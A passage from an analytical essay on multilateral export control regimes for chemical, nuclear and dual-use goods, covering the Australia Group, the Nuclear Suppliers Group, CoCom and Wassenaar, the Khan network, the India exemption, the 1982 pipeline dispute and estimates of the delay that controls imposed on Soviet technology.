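Syria bought from member states both before and after these reforms. In July 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite in 1983 and again in 1985, and several hundred tonnes of trimethyl phosphite in 1986. Both chemicals have ordinary industrial uses but are also precursors for nerve agents, and Hague thought it likely that Syria had used them to make such agents. Britain was a founding member of the Australia Group, so at least the 1986 sale came after Britain had begun coordinating controls with other members.

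In 2013 the German government disclosed that it had licensed exports of about 137 tonnes of chemicals to Syria between 2002 and 2006, including hydrogen fluoride and sodium fluoride, which can be used to make sarin. For comparison, Syria declared a stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of agents and precursors when it gave up its chemical weapons programme in 2013. The German government said that it had checked the stated civilian uses and had no evidence of misuse. These sales are less damning than the British ones, because nobody has shown where the chemicals went. But even with strict law and a larger licensing office, officials still had to judge whether the buyer was honest.

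The evidence on Iran points to suppliers outside the group. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* lists companies and other organisations in China, India and Russia among Iran's main sources of precursors and expertise. The list is based largely on American sanctions announcements since the late 1990s, so it reflects what the United States detected and chose to punish. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported that an Indian company, NEC, had helped Iraq buy chemical equipment and precursors in 1999, when United Nations sanctions were in force. India joined the Australia Group in 2018.

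### Lists, catch-all clauses and refusals

Iraq's buyers had exploited differences between national control lists, so the Australia Group began by drawing up common ones. In June 1985 its members started with a core list of five chemicals for which all of them would require export licences. In May 1986 they added a "warning list" of 35 chemicals, which governments circulated to industry so that firms could report suspicious orders. The core list grew slowly. Support for adding thionyl chloride, which is used to make both mustard and nerve agents, was growing at the 1987 meeting, but the members did not agree to add it until December 1988. Japan objected to expanding the warning list because its own existing controls already amounted to a ban on exports to Iran and Iraq. According to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists, the members agreed in May 1991 to control 50 precursors.

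An export control list works only if officials can recognise the chemicals on it. Firms often sell a chemical under one of several names, and Zanders found that many of these names did not appear on the Australia Group's list. Governments also tend to update lists after attacks. The group added the precursors of Novichok nerve agents in February 2020, two years after the agents were used in England. In July 2025 its members called for strict controls on chloropicrin exports because of allegations that the chemical had been used against Ukraine, according to IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group*.

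Germany adopted an early catch-all clause that required a licence for any unlisted item if the exporter knew it was for weapons production, partly because buyers had been splitting suspicious orders into lots too small to appear on a list. The Australia Group added catch-all powers to its guidelines in 2002. According to the Arms Control Association, exporters must also tell their government if they suspect that a buyer wants goods for chemical or biological weapons. The clause is weakest against a buyer with a good cover story, since a supplier who believed the story about the Hong Kong pharmaceutical factory would have had nothing to report.

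The "no undercut" rule is meant to stop members from filling orders that another member has refused. Members need to know about refusals to avoid undercutting them, so in 1989 they agreed to notify one another. They adopted the rule in June 1993 and wrote it into the 2002 guidelines. Under the guidelines, a government must consult the member that refused before it approves the same export to the same country, but it may still do so afterwards.

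Before the rule existed, stopping a sale could take repeated lobbying. Around 1990 the Dutch subsidiary of a British firm planned to build Iran a pesticide plant that would have processed a key precursor of the nerve agent VX. The United States lobbied within the Australia Group, and the Dutch government blocked the sale on condition that its role stayed confidential. Iran turned to Swiss and Italian firms, which withdrew after more American pressure, and European diplomats believed that construction had stopped. An automatic exchange of refusals saves much of this work among members, but it gives them no control over companies in non-member states.

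The group has therefore tried to get non-members to adopt its rules without joining. The Soviet Union introduced its own export rules for dual-use chemicals in early 1986, which suggests that some governments wanted controls for their own reasons. Since 2014 a state has been able to declare formally that it follows the group's guidelines and lists. Only Kazakhstan has done so, in 2015. Brockmann offers some reasons why: states may see adherence as second-class membership, it does not lead automatically to full membership, and the promised benefits are vague. But the group also influences states that have not formally adhered. The Philippines and Singapore, for instance, have adopted its lists in their own law, while Russia and China control some but not all of the listed items.

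### The Chemical Weapons Convention and the charge of discrimination

The Chemical Weapons Convention did more to bind outside suppliers than any of these arrangements. From April 1997, when it came into force, its members could not help anyone else to make chemical weapons, let alone make their own. The treaty also sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and sets rules for trade with states that have not joined:

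| Schedule | Examples | Exports to states outside the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Thionyl chloride, trimethyl phosphite | Only with an end-use certificate from the buyer's government |

India, China and Russia had all ratified the convention by the end of 1997. None belonged to the Australia Group, but each now had a legal duty to control its exporters. Indian and Chinese firms could no longer lawfully sell thiodiglycol to countries outside the convention, as Syria was until 2013. Losing access to some industrial chemicals also gave these countries a reason to join and accept inspections.

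The Chemical Weapons Convention still covers less than the Australia Group does. The group's list includes equipment and the fluorides that Germany sold to Syria, but the convention's schedules include neither. The convention also leaves trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between its members largely free. Iran ratified it in 1997, so a Chinese company could legally sell Iran thiodiglycol unless the company or the Chinese government knew that the chemical was for weapons.

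Developing countries have argued that the convention made the Australia Group unnecessary. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, points out that its members have already made a legally binding promise not to acquire these weapons. The convention also prohibits its members from maintaining trade restrictions that are incompatible with their obligations under it. Critics argue that a state that accepts inspections and is then refused a chemical is penalized without having broken any rule. They also complain that the group's admission criteria are too strict and that rejecting an applicant amounts to accusing it of wanting chemical weapons. China has taken up the wider complaint in three United Nations resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology.

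The group's members reply that their controls support the treaty, which forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. Their security argument is reasonable. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017. A government that sold precursors to every treaty member on request would have been relying on promises like Syria's. The objection about fairness is harder to answer, because the group meets in private, chooses its own members and sets rules that affect countries with no vote. Refusals are rare, so the resentment probably comes more from that exclusion than from lost trade.

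### Khan's second-hand centrifuges

Many factories could make thiodiglycol, but enrichment technology came from a few countries, and the founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had concentrated on keeping those countries in agreement. They had no plan for a buyer that began to sell. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, sold enrichment technology using Pakistan's stock of machines and his own list of suppliers.

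Iran was Khan's first known customer. In 1987 intermediaries offered it sample machines, drawings and materials for a plant of 2,000 centrifuges, and Iran told the IAEA that it had bought part of the package. In the mid-1990s it received components for about 500 centrifuges of the older P-1 model, which Pakistan was replacing with a better one. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan, told the Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuge parts from Pakistan to Iran for about $3 million. Inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium on equipment in Iran, and in 2005, after comparing them with parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that most of the traces had probably arrived with the imports.

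Libya ordered far more. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. It later ordered 10,000 of the newer P-2 machines and obtained drawings for a nuclear weapon. The network could not supply 10,000 centrifuges from Pakistani surplus, so it had parts made elsewhere. A factory in Malaysia made some of them, and its owners said they had thought they were supplying the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to Italy and removed containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and let inspectors examine what it had bought, so the evidence for these sales is unusually good.

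Less is known about North Korea. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that Khan had sent it nearly two dozen centrifuges of both models. That is far too few for a weapons programme but enough to serve as samples. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges. It is uncertain how much Khan's help contributed to the plant, since North Korea also bought materials elsewhere and has capable engineers.

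Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without the government's approval. Many outside analysts doubted this, because moving centrifuges out of a guarded military programme would have been difficult without some official help.

Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, nor did Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where Tahir had his business. But the network also depended on engineers and traders from Switzerland, Germany, Turkey and South Africa, all of which had joined by 2000. Some of these people had supplied Pakistan for decades. Rietz describes a German exporter whom a Stuttgart court imprisoned in July 1998 for selling Khan's laboratory "scoops", the small tubes that draw enriched gas out of a centrifuge. The defence argued that the tubes were not on the control list because they were still straight and therefore unfinished. The court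 disagreed because anyone could bend them by hand. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, another German dealer, Alfred Hempel, sold hundreds of tonnes of heavy water and supplied nuclear goods to Pakistan, India and South Africa. Khan's customers could therefore draw on both Pakistan's surplus and the skills of people whom member governments had failed to police.

### China's help to Pakistan

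China was an early nuclear supplier and long stayed outside the rules. It tested its first bomb in 1964 but joined the IAEA only in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. A declassified State Department paper from June 1983 concluded that China had helped Pakistan produce material for weapons and possibly design one. Khan later wrote that China had also supplied 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for two bombs. China has denied helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons, and Khan had reasons to spread the blame. But the weapon drawings that Libya handed over in 2004 reportedly included text in Chinese, which suggests that a design China had given to one buyer was passed on to another.

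China's behaviour changed after it joined the treaty, though not at once. In 1994 and 1995 a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to Khan's laboratory for centrifuge bearings. The order was worth only about $70,000, and China's leaders may not have known of it. The United States threatened sanctions, and in May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear plants that were not under safeguards. In 1997 it issued regulations on nuclear exports and joined the Zangger Committee.

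China could still sell Pakistan power reactors because it was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards only on the reactor and its fuel. Since 1992 the group had required full-scope safeguards, which cover all of the buyer's nuclear activities, and Pakistan would not accept them. China had agreed in 1991 to build a reactor at Chashma. In early May 2004 it signed a contract for a second one there, and about three weeks later the group admitted China as a member.

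## How the regimes widened and what new members cost

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven members and now has 48, including China, which joined in 2004. CoCom grew from seven members to 17, and the Australia Group from 15 states to 42. New members brought more of the world's supply under common rules, but each also gained a veto, because all three groups worked by consensus.

### Alliance, aid and European Union entry

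CoCom grew mostly in its first four years. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined early in 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953, bringing the membership to fifteen. Spain and Australia joined in the 1980s. Most members also belonged to NATO, though Iceland, a NATO member, never joined CoCom. New members agreed to follow the control list and the unanimity rule, and most were receiving American aid at the time.

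Japan's reasons for belonging to CoCom changed over the years. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, it joined because it depended on American aid and military protection and had no peace treaty with the Soviet Union. By 1979 the aid had ended, but CoCom's list gave Japanese officials a convenient excuse to refuse when the Soviet Union or China pressed Japan to sell ships or machinery of military value. They also had to consider other Asian countries, which bought a third of Japan's exports and would have reacted badly to any sign of revived militarism.

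The Nuclear Suppliers Group had admitted eight more European states by September 1977: Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. In March 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had advised against expansion because it would give the Soviet Union direct access to Western suppliers' dealings with Western customers. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) reports this warning and describes how the group later admitted every member of the European Union as a matter of policy. An official from one exporting country said that a few of these were "not real nuclear suppliers". The United States helped arrange side-payments for some candidates, on condition that they aligned their policies with the group's.

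Other governments follow the nuclear guidelines without joining. Brockmann counts six that have formally declared that they do, compared with one for the Australia Group. Reitmann thinks they do so partly to meet their obligations under Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

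The Australia Group's growth followed the end of the Cold War and the enlargement of the European Union.

| Period | New members | Total states |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Founders | 15 |
| Later in 1985 | Two more states | 17 |
| 1986–1990 | Three European states | 20 |
| 1991–1995 | Five former Soviet allies, Argentina, Finland, Sweden, Iceland | 29 |
| 1996 | South Korea | 30 |
| 2000–2001 | Cyprus, Turkey, Bulgaria | 33 |
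| 2004 | Five new members of the European Union | 38 |
| 2005–2007 | Ukraine, Croatia | 40 |
| 2013 | Mexico | 41 |
| 2018 | India | 42 |

European Union countries had a practical reason to want every member state in the Australia Group. Goods move freely within the union, so a buyer could exploit weak controls in one country to obtain chemicals from any of the others.

To join the Australia Group, a country must make, export or tranship controlled items, be a party in good standing to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, and control everything on the group's lists. It must also have penalties for violators and be willing to use them. Members first decide whether to consider an application, which spares a country with no chance the work of preparing one. They then examine the applicant's laws, and all of them must agree to admit it.

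The Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile exports, has been more flexible. Its members interpreted their guidelines generously to let in Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea without requiring them to give up offensive missiles.

### CoCom's successor

CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994, after its main target, the Soviet Union, had ceased to exist. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its 42 members include Russia, several former Soviet allies and, since 2017, India, but not China.

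Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom. It has a common control list but no named target, and each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale. Most members had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind when they founded it, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

As a Wassenaar member, Russia gained a say over the rules for the technology that CoCom had tried to keep from Moscow. A Wassenaar member can block a new control but, unlike a CoCom member, cannot veto another member's export. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that as relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the control list, kept selling sensitive items to unstable destinations and used information shared by members to gather intelligence.

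### The case for admitting states in sequence

Many international organisations begin with a few states and expand. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that founders may have good reason to plan it this way, admitting states one after another according to their preferences. They do not claim that this is the only explanation for small beginnings. Applied to a supplier regime that works by consensus, the argument needs five premises:

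1. States differ in how strict a rule they want, and the founders can tell which states want a strict one.
2. A group that starts with no rule can agree only on what its least willing member accepts.
3. A rule already in force is hard to weaken, because any member can veto the change.
4. Membership offers outsiders something they value, so they will accept a stricter rule than they would have negotiated themselves.
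5. Members apply the rules they have accepted.

Suppose five states want rules with a strictness of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. If all five negotiate together, they get a rule of 3. If the three strictest states start alone, they get a rule of 7, and the other two can then join on those terms or stay out. If those two value membership enough to join, the group has the same five members but a rule of 7. The newcomers would like to weaken it, but the founders can refuse.

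Downs and his colleagues call this kind of result a "structure-induced equilibrium", meaning that the group's way of making decisions keeps it stable. The same members with the same preferences would have settled on a different rule if they had all started together.

The veto that protects an old rule can also stop members from updating it. Suppose that after ten years the list omits many new products, so the rule of 7 now works like a rule of 5. Restoring it needs everyone's consent, and the states that wanted 4 and 3 have no reason to agree, so admitting them late has preserved only the rule's wording.

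The Australia Group fits the theory best. Its founders had all introduced controls before they met, and later members had to accept the full lists. European Union membership gave some of them a reason to accept, and others probably wanted a reputation as a safe place to do business in advanced technology.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group fits this argument poorly. Kissinger chose the founders because they were important exporters, and one of them, France, was less willing to accept strict rules than most of the states that joined later. As the second premise predicts, the 1978 guidelines went only as far as France would accept. But the group adopted its strictest rules in 1992 because France had changed its mind, not because the group had started small. The group had more members by then than in 1978, and this did not prevent the stricter rules.

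### More members, but not always longer lists

CoCom's list allows a more direct test, because there are estimates of its length for several dates between 1949 and 1976. The membership column below is based on accession dates and counts all seven founders from the start.

| Date | Entries on the embargo list | Members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | 7 |
| January 1952 | 285 | 11 or 12 |
| March 1954 | 265 | 15 |
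| August 1954 | 170 | 15 |
| July 1958 | 118 | 15 |
| August 1965 | 161 | 15 |
| March 1976 | 149 | 15 |

The list more than tripled while membership grew by more than half, the opposite of what one would expect if every new veto made agreement harder. The Korean War is the likely explanation. The same fifteen members then cut the list by more than half between March 1954 and July 1958, after the fighting had stopped and the Europeans had pressed for more trade with the East. The length of the list tracked the Cold War more closely than it tracked the number of members.

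Controls on China followed a similar course. During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate committee, ChinCom, to run restrictions on China that were tighter than those on the Soviet Union. They ended the difference in 1957.

These figures complicate the claim in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that export controls expand over time even when governments mean to keep them narrow. Its evidence comes largely from the United States in the late 1970s and the 1980s. In 1976 an American report argued for controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products. The Defense Department then listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology, and the United States urged its allies to adopt wider controls too. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it pressed them to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including models in ordinary commercial use.

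A count of entries can also miss an expansion, because a single entry on computers may cover far more goods than one on a particular valve. The American government said in 1978 that most changes in CoCom's reviews by then were updates to technical descriptions. The 149 entries of 1976 may therefore have restricted either more trade or less than the 118 of 1958. The record supports a narrower claim than the article's, namely that controls tend to grow in a crisis and that members who want the trade can later shrink them.

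### Russian fuel for Tarapur

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group can weaken a rule without changing its text by interpreting it in their own favor. The group's 1992 rule barred sales of reactors and fuel to India because India would not accept full-scope safeguards. Russia wanted to sell India power reactors and argued that a 1988 agreement exempted them. The United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract for those reactors. Russia provided none and went ahead with the sale, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

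In 2001 Russia also supplied fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, on India's west coast, citing the exception for exports essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Almost every other member thought the sale broke the guidelines, and in 2004 Russia suspended supplies. In 2006 it cited the exception again and met little opposition.

American policy had changed. In 2005 the United States and India announced that they would negotiate their own nuclear cooperation agreement, which could take effect only if the group exempted India from its rule. The United States could hardly object to Russian fuel while seeking permission to sell reactors. Some observers think Russia was in any case following an older example, since other suppliers, beginning with France, had provided fuel for Tarapur after the United States stopped.

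### The exemption for India

The United States first considered asking for an exemption based on criteria that India would have to meet, but then joined France and Russia in insisting on an exemption for India alone. All three hoped to sell reactors to India, whose government forecast that its nuclear capacity might grow tenfold by 2020. That forecast proved unfounded. The American company Westinghouse later outlined a deal for six reactors that may have been worth more than $20 billion. Some American strategists also said openly that the agreement was meant to offset China's growing power.

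Several members had reservations about favourable treatment for India. The most prominent critics were Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have small nuclear industries and no nuclear power stations. They considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty the foundation of the system and did not want to reward a state that had refused to join it. The United States put diplomatic pressure on the doubters, and in September 2008 the group granted the exemption by consensus.

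This episode is evidence against the first premise of the sequential theory, or at least against the assumption that founders stay the strictest members. Three of the original seven led the effort to relax the rule, while small countries that had joined later wanted to keep it. The third premise also gave little protection, because although any critic could have blocked the exemption, doing so meant holding out against the United States, France and Russia together.

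### China's reactors for Pakistan

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it told the group that it would go on supplying fuel for two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. It did not mention plans for more reactors. In 2006 Pakistani officials said that China intended to sell additional reactors but would not announce them until India's agreement with the United States had won approval.

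In 2010 China said that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered two new reactors, Chashma-3 and Chashma-4. Russia had made a similar argument over India. The United States formally disputed China's claim, and China offered no evidence of a prior contract. By 2017 the group no longer actively pursued the matter at its meetings, and China was also building reactors at Karachi.

Admitting China did not clearly make things worse in Pakistan, since China could have sold the same reactors from outside the group without breaking the group's guidelines. But its sales as a member weakened the rule, which now had a second, unofficial exception alongside the formal one for India. Still, officials from other member governments were broadly confident in 2017 that neither China nor Russia would knowingly supply listed nuclear items to a country trying to build weapons. China's help to Pakistan's weapons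 programme in the 1980s had been much more dangerous than a breach of the group's terms for selling power reactors.

### The dispute over Indian membership

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has considered admitting India as a full member since 2011. Supporters argue that the group cannot remain credible in the long run unless it includes every state with nuclear weapons and sensitive nuclear technology. The Obama administration pressed hard for India's admission in 2016 and may have overcome nearly all opposition except China's.

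China's position had been hardening. By 2015 it was linking the question to its own exclusion from the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United States was unwilling to let China join that regime because of alleged missile-related exports to North Korea and Pakistan. China later insisted that India first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. India will not do this because it would have to give up its nuclear arsenal.

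The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) states that the group has refused India and Pakistan because neither is a party to the treaty. But some participants and senior Indian diplomats think China opposes India's membership because the two countries are rivals. Membership would strengthen India's case for a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, which China opposes, and might help India compete with China in exporting reactors. India has meanwhile joined Wassenaar and the Australia Group, where China has no vote. This fits the rivalry explanation but does not prove it, because neither group is based on the nuclear treaty.

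Members also worried about how India would use a veto. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chairman of the group, got India to agree in principle not to block Pakistan later. Even so, the group has not admitted either country.

### Russia inside and outside

The repercussions of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have increasingly hampered the other export control regimes, according to Brockmann. The Australia Group, the only regime without Russia, has been the most consistent at agreeing changes to its lists, and Russia's absence is probably part of the reason.

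But the Australia Group also has simpler procedures. Licensing officials can usually approve list changes at their own meeting without sending them to the full membership. Between meetings, the group has sometimes circulated a change and adopted it when nobody objected by a deadline. Even without Russia, the group has made no major reform in the past ten years.

Moscow's veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also did little harm while Moscow and Washington wanted the same rules. During the Cold War the two had an understanding to "keep our politics out of the NSG", in the words of one participant. They worked together when a West German exporter was diverting Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan. The Soviet authorities also cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were shipping heavy water abroad in lots just under the 1,000 kilograms that would have triggered controls.

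Calculating the ungoverned share gives a rough idea of when a difficult supplier is worth admitting. Suppose a group's members make 80% of world supply and let 5% of their output escape the rules. The group then governs 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, of world supply. Admitting a state that makes 10% of world supply and lets 30% of its output escape adds 7 percentage points, bringing the governed share to 83%.

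If the new member blocks updates to the list, more of the older members' output will escape control as new products appear. Once the share that escapes rises from 5% to 13.75%, the older members govern only 69% of world supply, and the whole group governs 76%, the same as before the admission. Any further rise leaves the group worse off than if it had not admitted the new member. A list of chemical precursors may take decades to become that outdated, but a list that defines advanced electronics by their performance could do so in a few years, so a veto over Wassenaar's list is especially damaging.

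### The pipeline dispute of 1982

A member that cannot persuade the others to adopt a stricter rule may try to impose it through its own law. The United States could attempt this in CoCom through re-export control, which its allies already resented. West German officials complained in 1979 that Washington could refuse a re-export licence for political reasons that were incomprehensible abroad, and French officials suspected that delays gave American companies an advantage.

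The most serious clash concerned a pipeline of about 3,000 miles to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that its allies would come to depend on Soviet gas, and that the Soviet Union would spend the earnings on Western technology. European governments wanted orders for their struggling engineering firms and an alternative to Middle Eastern oil. CoCom's rules permitted much of the trade in oil and gas equipment. In December 1981 France approved the sale of an electronic system for controlling the flow of gas and announced that it would not submit the sale to CoCom, because it did not consider the system strategic.

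That month Poland's communist government declared martial law, and President Reagan responded by banning American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. General Electric lost a $175 million order for rotors and other parts that British, Italian and West German firms needed for the pipeline's compressors, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982). But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors under licence from General Electric. Reagan therefore extended the ban in June 1982 to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms using American licences. An American official later told ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy, that this followed "a huge and bloody internal administration debate".

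Nephew (2019) writes in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* that the threat at first led European firms to begin complying, as one would expect of businesses with more to lose in America than in the Soviet Union. Their governments then ordered them not to. France told its companies in July to honour their contracts, and Britain gave four firms similar orders in August under a law protecting its trading interests. When Dresser Industries of Dallas told its French subsidiary to stop work on the Soviet order, the French government used a 1959 law to requisition the subsidiary's services and make it continue.

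The firms now had to break either American law or their own country's. When a French freighter left Le Havre with three compressors in late August, the United States barred Dresser France and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Within days senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalties. Italian, British and West German companies that shipped equipment in September and October lost access only to American oil and gas equipment and technology. Nephew describes the penalties as a ban on commerce with the United States, which overstates those imposed on the later offenders.

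The United States' own conduct made it harder to ask its allies for sacrifices. Reagan had campaigned against the embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union and refused to restore it, which let American farmers keep selling to a market that was restricted for European engineers. In 1981 he also asked Japan to stop the manufacturer Komatsu from selling pipe-laying machines to the Soviet Union. Ten days after Japan's prime minister agreed, the United States licensed Komatsu's American competitor, Caterpillar, to sell similar machines there. Hardt and Gold note that the licence forbade their use on the export pipeline, but the Japanese could still see that an American firm had won the business.

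On 13 November 1982 Reagan lifted both the original ban and its extension. He presented this as part of an understanding with the allies, but the British and French foreign ministers said the United States had decided alone. Over the next six months European firms signed contracts with the Soviet Union worth $1.5 billion. American companies found it harder to sell to European customers, who feared another embargo. The United States still relies on re-export control, most recently for chips, but it applies only to foreign firms that keep using American technology, and the pipeline dispute gave those firms a reason to look for substitutes.

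## How much delay leaky controls bought

American officials in 1950 called their export controls "a delaying tactic", so delay is a fair standard for judging CoCom. Measuring it requires comparing the Soviet Union's progress under the controls with the progress it would have made without them. Officials and historians have had to guess at the second part, and many of their estimates measure something other than delay.

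Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a certain year the West is five years ahead of the Soviet Union under the leaky controls that actually exist. It would have been three years ahead with no controls and eleven years ahead with controls that let nothing through. The leaks have then taken six years off the lead (11 − 5), but the controls have still added two (5 − 3), so a critic who counts the leaks and a defender who points to the delay would both be right.

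However, only the five-year lead is observable. If the West would also have been five years ahead without controls, the controls added no delay, and the reports of smuggling would look the same. The controls could even have shortened the lead by pushing the target country to build industries it would otherwise have neglected.

### Estimates of the Western lead

*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics sector contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain was assessing his own programme, and the plainest reading of his estimate is that two to five years was the whole lead, of which the controls accounted for an unstated part.

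In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. It attributed most of this change to equipment that Soviet buyers had acquired. Based on the midpoints of those ranges, the lead shrank by six years in a decade, so Soviet industry covered in ten years what had taken the West sixteen.

These two estimates cannot both describe the same lead. If the lead had shrunk steadily from eleven years in 1975 to five in 1985, it would have been about nine years in 1978, well above Mountain's range. Mountain may have meant only the part of the lead due to controls, or the lead in electronics generally, whereas the later estimate was for microelectronics.

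The 1985 estimate mainly measures leakage. It corresponds to the six years lost through leaks in the invented example, and it doesn't show how far ahead the West would have been without controls. Even as a measure of leakage, it assumes that the lead would otherwise have stayed at 10–12 years. Without the imported equipment, the lead might have grown, or Soviet engineers might have narrowed it by themselves.

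Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet trade, assessed the effect of the embargo itself. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, he concluded in a 1981 book that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay Soviet progress. This is the most relevant of the three judgements, but Hanson did not estimate the delay in years.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense also reported that Western technology saved individual Soviet projects time, up to two years for advanced projects and up to five for those at an early stage. For example, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years in developing a new fire-control radar, which directs an aircraft's weapons at a target. But the Pentagon thought the basic time needed to field a new weapon had stayed about the same. The Soviet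 Union was mostly getting better weapons on its usual schedule, and an estimate of delay in years can leave out that gain.

It is also unclear how much of this bears on CoCom, since spies, not traders, obtained papers such as those on the F-18.

The collection programme's finances are another reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was simply saving effort. Soviet ministries credited it with saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, but its purchasing budget for those years was about 2.5 billion. The collectors may not have spent it all, and the savings figure excluded capital costs. Still, the programme may have cost more than it saved, in which case its value lay in better weapons and faster research.

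### What the Soviet economy did with the technology

The main rival explanation for the Soviet lag is that the economy could not absorb the technology it obtained. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union "was thwarted less by CoCom than by itself".

Central planners judged Soviet factory managers by whether they met their output quotas, and installing a new process interrupted production. Managers gained little by taking that risk, because no competitor was going to take their customers. Even managers who wanted a new process needed new materials and parts from other industries, and Soviet industries had few direct links with one another. Western firms could get such materials and parts from suppliers on three continents.

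Copying also took time. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced and equipped a Western-style plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology. Copying therefore kept the Soviet Union behind even when the copies worked.

Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet organisations competed with one another for foreign computers. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM machine, and often outbid each other. Soviet industry also had little access to the practical knowledge of American computer engineers. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had moved to the Soviet Union, made some breakthroughs possible, but such cases were rare.

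The best evidence for the absorption argument comes from the Soviet chemical industry, which bought equipment from Western exporters. Hanson found that these purchases led to continued dependence on imports. If access had been the main problem, they should have helped the industry become self-sufficient. At one plant, the managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise.

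The chemical industry is an imperfect guide to the weapons industry, though. Soviet weapons makers got priority for money, equipment and the best scientists, and they were reasonably good at innovation. The Office of the Secretary of Defense blamed weak incentives, inflexible bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West for the Soviet Union's continuing technological dependence. But it also thought the Soviets were far better at assimilating foreign equipment than American officials had previously believed.

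Export controls can also make absorption worse, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. A lawful buyer usually gets training, spare parts and support from the manufacturer. A buyer who uses smugglers may get only the machine, although some smugglers arranged installation and servicing. The embargo may therefore have caused some of what looks like Soviet inefficiency.

The Pentagon estimated that Soviet industry halved the Western lead in microelectronics after acquiring imported equipment. This is evidence that access mattered, even though it also seems to show that CoCom failed. If poor absorption had been the only obstacle, the equipment would have done little to narrow the gap. The estimate therefore implies that a lack of equipment had been holding Soviet industry back, and that keeping more of it out would have delayed it longer, at least in microelectronics.

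Poor absorption of technology probably held back the Soviet economy as a whole more than CoCom did, though CoCom plausibly added a few years to the Soviet lag in microelectronics. Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favourably, writing that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They describe the same lag as *Hard Then, Harder Now* but attribute more of it to the controls. The disagreement matters for later regimes because a target that absorbs technology well, as China does according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, would lack the weakness that made CoCom look effective.

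### Could states build centrifuges without help?

To estimate how long supplier controls delayed nuclear weapons programs, researchers would need to compare restricted states with one that wanted a bomb and could buy whatever it liked. They have no such case, so they have looked at states that had little or no foreign help to see whether the lack of it stopped them.

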